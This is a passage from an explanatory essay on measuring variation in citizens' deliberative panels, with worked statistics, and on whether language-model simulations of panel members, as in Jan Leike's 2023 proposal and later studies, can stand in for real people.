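This is the same calculation as for neighbours who think alike, except that discussion creates the similarity. A very small correlation has a large effect in a large group. For one panel of 1,000 with τ = 0.05, ρ is about 0.01, but the design effect is 10.9, so the panel counts as about 92 independent people. In groups of ten, the same correlation would give a design effect of 1.09. If everyone in each group of ten ended up with the same answer, ρ would be 1, and 1,000 people would count as 100.

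Random assignment makes ρ fairly easy to estimate. Suppose that 1,000 people talk in 100 rooms of ten and answer on a ten-point scale, and that answers within a room have a standard deviation of 2.5. By chance alone, room averages would have a standard deviation of 2.5/√10, or 0.79. If their actual standard deviation is 1.0, the extra variance is 1.0² − 0.79² = 0.375, so discussion adds a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between rooms. Then ρ is 0.375/(0.375 + 6.25), or 0.057, and the design effect is about 1.5.

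### Ways to measure the variation

Organisers can estimate how much a verdict would vary in several ways, which detect different errors. For the question with σ² = 0.25 and τ of 5 points, suppose also that a different team of organisers, with different experts and materials, would shift the result by a typical 3 points, and that refusals make every panel's result 10 points too high. This is roughly what each method would report as the standard deviation for a panel of 1,000:

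| Method | Reported variation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap from one panel | 1.6 points | Discussion, organisers, refusals |
| Recruits split into separate panels by one team | 5.2 points | Organisers, refusals |
| Independent panels by different teams | 6.0 points | Refusals |
| Adding people to one panel until its verdict settles | Close to zero | All of these |

The bootstrap draws new panels of the same size from the members' own answers, with replacement, and measures how much the result changes. The synthetic juries used a version of it. It is cheap because it needs no new participants, but it also includes no new conversations. If everyone on the original panel agrees, everyone on each new panel will too, so the estimated uncertainty will be zero. Organisers can improve the method by drawing whole discussion groups instead of individuals, which captures differences between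 groups.

A bootstrap measures how much results vary with whatever is redrawn. Goyal and colleagues calculated their margins of error by redrawing questions 10,000 times, so the margins indicate how the results might change with other questions on similar topics. They don't cover how the results might change with other participants, or with the same participants in different rooms.

Splitting the sample works only if organisers do it before anyone talks. If 1,000 recruits deliberate in two separate panels of 500, the difference between the verdicts will have a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If they deliberate together and organisers split their answers in half afterwards, the difference will typically be only 3.2 points, because both halves heard the same discussion.

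Separate panels detect the most errors, but only if they are really independent. Two teams that use the same briefing documents may make the same mistakes.

A verdict that stops moving as people are added doesn't show that the sample is large enough, because any average eventually stops moving. After 1,000 answers, ten more can't change it by more than about one percentage point, even if all ten people agree. In Pólya's urn, where each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, the mix of colours settles in every run, but at a different value from one run to the next.

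Stopping as soon as one side's lead exceeds the margin of error can be similarly misleading. If the population is evenly divided and people answer independently, one check at the usual 95% level has a 5% chance of finding a majority that doesn't exist. With ten checks at equal intervals, the chance rises to about 19%. Organisers can prevent this increase by requiring a larger lead at each check.

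### How little two panels reveal

Even perfectly independent panels measure variation badly if there are only a few of them. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the verdicts of *R* panels, calculated in the usual way by dividing by *R* − 1. If verdicts follow a normal distribution with true variance V, then (*R* − 1)*s*²/V follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve whose shape depends only on *R*. This gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation:

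| Panels | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × *s* | 32 × *s* |
| 5 | 0.60 × *s* | 2.9 × *s* |
| 10 | 0.69 × *s* | 1.8 × *s* |
| 30 | 0.80 × *s* | 1.3 × *s* |
| 100 | 0.88 × *s* | 1.2 × *s* |

If two panels report 48% and 52% support, *s* is 2.8 points. The interval runs from 1.3 to 90 points, and 90 is more than a percentage can vary, so two panels give no useful upper limit on the variation. They might agree because panels always agree on this question, or by chance.

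The interval also covers sampling error and process variation together, and separating them takes larger panels. Suppose the verdicts of ten panels of 100 people have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The true figure could be from 4.9 to 13. Sampling error alone would produce 5 points, so the organisers can't rule out that discussion added no variation. If ten panels of 1,000 have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, the interval is 3.6 to 9.6. Sampling error alone would produce only 1.6, so discussion must have added some variation. Large panels are therefore better for measuring process variation, although small ones are better for averaging it out.

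A deliberative poll with many small-group discussions gives a precise estimate of how much the discussions differ, since each one is a replicate. The first of the two Meta polls had 2,069. But the participants all had the same briefing materials and expert sessions, so the whole event counts as one panel for anything that depends on those.

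## Simulated people: what more runs can and cannot fix

Measuring how much verdicts vary takes dozens of separate panels, and most organisers can afford only one. If a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could play all the members, designers could hold thousands of panels cheaply. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested something close to this in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), a blog post subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models".

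### Leike's proposal

Leike notes that technology companies alone make most of the decisions about what people may use an AI for and how it behaves by default. A small random group of citizens could deliberate and decide instead. But he estimates that a reasonably representative group would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a developer may have millions of such questions. A language model could imitate the process far more cheaply. He estimates that one dollar would pay for tens of hours of simulated deliberation even in 2023.

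His proposal has four steps:

1. Collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record what they say and decide. AI assistants look up facts for them, so that they can concentrate on the value judgments.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background.
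4. For a new question, have copies of the model deliberate, each with a different background, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

For the background, each participant could write a page or two about her upbringing, politics, firm moral views and formative experiences. Leike thinks demographic labels are too crude, because people with the same label often disagree. He considers three ways to combine the conclusions: discussion until the members reach a compromise, ordinary voting, and quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, people can cast extra votes on what they care about most, but each extra vote costs more than the last. Designers can prevent simulated voters from trading votes, which real voters could do illegally.

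In one use he imagines, ChatGPT has a button for objecting to an answer. Pressing it starts a simulated panel, and the user can read the discussion or join it. If the panel disagrees with ChatGPT's answer, the case can go to human reviewers.

Leike doesn't say how many groups to record or simulate. The number recorded matters because the people in those groups are a sample. If 500 people take part in step 2 and the model learns their views perfectly, it also learns their sampling error, which is typically 2.2 points on an evenly divided question. Simulating a million panels from that model won't reduce this error.

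Leike suggests three ways to check the model. Designers can measure how well it predicts the participants' exact words, but this mostly tests phrasing. They can ask participants how well it represents them. Or they can compare its decisions with those of real panels, which he considers closest to what matters, though it costs the most. He also wants designers to keep checking some results against real people, and to rerun each deliberation with different backgrounds to see whether the outcome changes.

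### What simulation makes cheap

Simulated people can deliberate on the same question repeatedly with no memory of earlier runs, so designers can separate sampling error from process variation. This is very hard to do with real people, because they remember the first deliberation.

For example, they could draw 100 simulated panels of 100 members each and run every panel ten times. Suppose repeated runs of the same panel have a standard deviation of 5 points. This is process variation, since the members haven't changed. Suppose also the panels' ten-run averages have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The process variation remaining in those averages has a variance of 5²/10 = 2.5. Subtracting it from 5.2² leaves about 25, so sampling error also has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

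Designers could also change one thing at a time, such as who speaks first or which expert gives the briefing, to find out where the variation comes from.

These figures describe the simulator, and real people may behave differently. If simulated members are harder to sway than real ones, their panels will vary less from run to run, and the designers will underestimate how much the results of human panels would vary.

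### The error that stays

Let *b* be the model bias, here the difference between what simulated panels conclude on average and the population verdict. If designers average *R* panels of *n* simulated people, then

mean squared error = σ²/(*Rn*) + τ²/*R* + *b*²

The first two terms, for sampling and discussion, are the same as for human panels. More runs reduce both of them but leave *b*² as it was. The square root of the whole expression, the root-mean-square error, is the typical size of the total error. With σ² = 0.25, τ = 0.05, *b* = 0.05 and panels of 100, it falls as follows:

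| Simulated panels | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 0.7 points | 5.05 points |
| 10,000 | 0.07 points | 5.00 points |

No number of runs brings the total below 5 points. After about 20 panels, it is within 5% of that limit, so the other 9,980 barely lower it.

We can also ask how many human panels the simulation is worth. An average of human panels whose only errors are random is as accurate as unlimited simulated panels when the number of human panels is

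(σ²/*n* + τ²) / *b*²

In this example, the answer is two. If the designers reduced the bias to 1 point, the answer would be 50. So once they have a few dozen runs, they should spend any remaining money on a better model.

Human panels can be biased too. If refusals push every human result 10 points too high, a simulation with a bias of 5 points is more accurate than any number of human panels. But a model trained on data from the people who agreed to take part may well reproduce that bias and add some of its own.

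### How many people is a language model worth?

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) expresses the quality of a simulation as an effective sample size. In one of its examples, 40% of people would say yes to a question, but 60% of a model's simulated people do. With six or fewer simulated answers, the margin of error is too wide to be useful. More answers narrow it around the model's 60%, and with 18 or more it no longer includes the true 40%.

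Their method uses questions that real people have already answered. For each question, it builds a confidence interval from the first *k* simulated answers and checks whether the interval includes the average human answer. It then finds the largest *k* such that, at that *k* and every smaller one, the intervals include the human average on nearly all the questions. For 95% reliability, the intervals may miss the recorded human average on only 2.5% of questions. The limit is this strict because the recorded average comes from a sample, so up to half of the intervals that miss the true average could still include the recorded one.

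An ordinary interval around a wrong value can't reach 95% reliability at any sample size. Huang and colleagues therefore widen their intervals, using a factor of 2 in the experiments, and divide *k* by the same factor to get the effective sample size.

They compare a language model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. In this comparison, the model contains κ real people, drawn at random from the population, and each query goes to one of them. Additional queries go to the same κ people. If κ is 58, then 100 simulated answers give about as much information as 37 independent people, 1,000 answers as much as 55, and a million answers as much as 58.

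A 2026 revision of the paper tested eight models. On 385 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o did best, with an effective sample size of about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model had an effective sample size of about 20 or less. A likely reason is that the models can solve problems that many pupils get wrong.

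The newest model tested, GPT-5 mini, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. But newer models don't always simulate the public better. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the eight, came third on the opinion questions, ahead of GPT-5 mini.

Even a score of 58 probably overstates the simulation's accuracy. The experiments used a cautious interval that is valid for any sample size but much wider than the one a pollster would use. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The paper's formula then gives an interval of more than 27 points either way for a score of 58, whereas a random sample of 58 people would have a margin of about 6 points. The score is useful for comparing models, but designers shouldn't expect a score of 58 to mean the accuracy of a 58-person poll.

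The method's guarantee covers a typical question from the same source as the test questions. With 231 test questions, or three-fifths of the opinion set, the proven reliability is about 86% rather than the targeted 95%, although the intervals came close to the target on held-back questions. A designer who wants to know what people would do with distant galaxies has no comparable set of questions with known answers, so a good score on opinion surveys may not carry over to those questions.

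### Too little variety

A model can give the right average answer and still make people too similar. Huang and colleagues allow for this by measuring the mismatch on a yes-or-no question as

(human share − model share)² / (model share × (1 − model share))

The denominator is small when nearly all the simulated people agree. Suppose 60% of humans would say yes. If 80% of simulated people do, the mismatch is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. If 95% do, it is 0.1225/0.0475, or about 2.6. The gap between the shares less than doubles, but the mismatch becomes about ten times as large.

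This measure combines error in the average with lack of variety, so designers should also compare the spread of answers directly. If simulated answers have half the standard deviation of human ones, the usual formula gives a sample size only a quarter as large as needed.

Low variety is most dangerous when a few people have a great deal to lose. The earlier plan, from which 99% of people gain 0.5 and 1% lose 100, should fail. But if the model turns nine-tenths of the losers into typical people, only one simulated person in 1,000 will lose. For every 1,000 people, the gains then total 999 × 0.5 = 499.5 and the loss is 100, so the plan passes. A small human sample might approve this plan by bad luck, but a very large simulated one would approve it every time.

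Leike expects the model to carry over harmful stereotypes from its original training and to do worse on very unusual views. More detailed backgrounds should help, but only if the model uses them. He says designers could even simulate people who may not exist, such as an Asian trans man born in Sweden in the 1950s who likes Greg Egan's novels. But they couldn't check the result because, as Leike points out, validation works only when the backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the deliberation.

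### Simulated members and real groups

Some researchers build each simulated person, or agent, from a real one. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and co-authors made about 1,000 agents from interviews with real people. Interviews can supply the kind of detail that Leike wants, but good imitations of individuals don't guarantee an accurate total. Suppose a population is split evenly between yes and no, and 85% of agents give their person's answer. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, the agents' yes share is still 50%. If every mistake turns a no into a yes, it is 65%.

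*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Leike's third step. It describes training language models to stand in for individual people in a process for finding consensus. It defines a good representative as one that leads the process to the same outcome as the person would have, even if it uses different words. The paper reports that this kind of training is feasible.

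That is encouraging, but small errors can add up when every member is simulated. Suppose a group of ten settles on its members' average, and each simulated member's position is 10 points higher than the real person's. Replacing one person raises the result by 1 point, while replacing all ten raises it by 10.

A stricter test is to simulate a whole event and compare it with the original. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) does this for a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. They put the agents through the same surveys and deliberation, then compared the results at each stage with the real panel's.

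The agents failed to match even the first survey, so there was an error before any discussion. They also gave too little weight to arguments attributed to other participants. This second error is more worrying for Leike's proposal, because a simulated panel is supposed to show how people affect one another. If human discussion adds a standard deviation of 5 points between panels but agents respond to each other only half as strongly, simulated panels of 1,000 will vary by about 3 points, while human panels would vary by 5.2.

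The researchers also tested whether agents change their opinions because of what other agents tell them or would change them anyway. Real people in the Meta polls often changed their answers when they simply took a survey twice, so a simulation needs a control group too. An agent that moves from no to yes during a discussion might have moved just as far without it.

This is one poll, and better models or prompts might improve the result. Leike listed simulating people who change their minds as a technical weakness of his proposal. A match with a famous old poll would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's training data may have included the result.

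### When all the panels agree

If 1,000 independent human panels all reached the same verdict, that would be strong evidence that people converge on that question. The same result from 1,000 simulated panels would be much weaker evidence, because one model simulates every member of every panel. If its training favours one side, that side can win in every panel even if real people would split evenly.

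Suppose humanity would split 50/50 after deliberation, but 70% of simulated people would say yes. Almost all panels of 100 simulated people will then have a majority for yes. The bootstrap, or any other check that only redraws simulated people, will show a small error despite the 20-point gap. Giving the members very different backgrounds doesn't prevent this gap if the model only changes how they talk and gives them all similar reasons.

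Designers can reduce bias by averaging several models, but only the part of the bias that the models don't share. Suppose each model has a shared bias of 3 points and an independent bias of 4, which combine to √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Averaging eight such models reduces the total to √(3² + 4²/8), or about 3.3 points, and adding more models can never reduce it below 3. The shared part may be large, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. Models can therefore all agree and still be wrong, although any disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong.

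This also limits what designers can learn about whether people's values would really converge. Leike's question of how to make simulated people better informed without changing their values is especially hard to answer. If all of them become utilitarians after a thousand simulated years of study, the arguments might be ones that would convince real humans, or the model might just associate education with utilitarianism.

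### Estimating the bias with human panels

To estimate *b*, designers can put the same question to human panels whose deliberations the model has never seen. With the figures used above, one panel of 100 has a random error of 7.1 points, so it can't reliably detect a bias of 5. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 50 panels, or 5,000 people. Those panels would already give the designers a good human answer to that question, so they would no longer need the simulation.

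Human panels are more useful for finding out how far the simulation can be trusted on other questions. The designers could choose many questions at random, hold one human panel on each and record the difference *d* between the human and simulated results. If the simulations have so many runs that their own random error is negligible, then

average *b*² = average *d*² − (σ²/*n* + τ²)

Suppose the root-mean-square difference is 8.7 points. The mean squared difference is then about 75, of which the human panels' random error accounts for 50. The remaining 25 implies a typical bias of 5 points.

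This takes a lot of panels. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the typical bias runs from 0 to about 7.6 points with 40 questions, and from about 4 to 6 points with 400. At hundreds of thousands of dollars each, 400 panels would cost around $100 million. That is very little to spend on a decision about humanity's whole future, though it is a lot for a chatbot's content policy.

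Designers can save money by testing the stages separately, as the researchers did with the Korean poll. They can use ordinary surveys, many of which already exist, to measure the error before discussion, and need new panels only to measure the effect of discussion. If the simulation is consistently too high on some type of question, they can also subtract the average difference, leaving only the part of the bias that varies unpredictably.

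Once researchers know a simulation's typical bias, they can combine its results with human ones. Suppose that on a new question, a human panel of 100 has an error of 7.1 points and a large simulation has an error of 5. If these errors are independent and the bias is equally likely to go either way, the most accurate weighted average gives the human panel one-third of the weight and the simulation two-thirds. Its error is about 4.1 points, the same as from averaging three human panels of 100.

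But the comparison measures bias only relative to the human panels. If the same kinds of people refuse to join both the panels used for training and those used for checking, the simulation can agree with the checking panels and both be wrong. Ordinary panels also show what people conclude after several days with limited information, so a simulation that matched them perfectly could still be far from what people would conclude after ideal reflection.

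### Should simulated panels replace citizens?

The case for simulation is strongest when the alternative is to consult nobody. During a new pandemic, a health official may have to decide on travel rules within days, and recruiting a citizens' panel takes much longer. A simulated panel could list options and objections in minutes, which real communities could then correct. Simulations could also add views missing from a small local meeting, or help organisers test a programme before they pay for a real event.

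But a simulated panel's draft influences the discussion that follows. If the model omits an option that matters to a poor community with little text online, people who respond to the draft may never discuss it. Officials may also find it convenient to treat the simulation as consultation and skip the meeting. So a simulated panel is safest when it adds to the options that real people consider and those people can easily add others.

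There are reasons not to replace citizens with simulations even if the simulations are accurate. People may accept a decision partly because other people like them made it, had to give reasons and can answer for it. Leike concedes that when a simulated panel makes a bad decision, designers can debug the system but there is nobody to hold responsible. Nearly everyone would also have to trust a technology they don't understand. Real participants often learn about the issue and come to trust one another, benefits that people don't get from being simulated.

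A defender of simulation can reply that a human panel of 1,000 also leaves out almost all of humanity, and that anyone could inspect a public simulation or rerun it with their own background included. This would help people notice when a model misrepresents them, but they couldn't change the outcome unless somebody was obliged to act on their complaints. Leike accepts much of the case against replacing people with simulations, since he wants people involved in every important decision and presents simulation as a cheap approximation for the many smaller ones.

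CEV is harder to fit into this division. It concerns the most important decision of all, yet it requires simulation, because no real panel can think for a thousand years or learn everything an AI knows. Leike's proposal avoids the problem by aiming only at people's present values. As those values change, designers would record new human deliberations and retrain the model, so moral progress would be no faster than it is among real people. This keeps the simulation close to something designers can check, but gives up most of the extrapolation.
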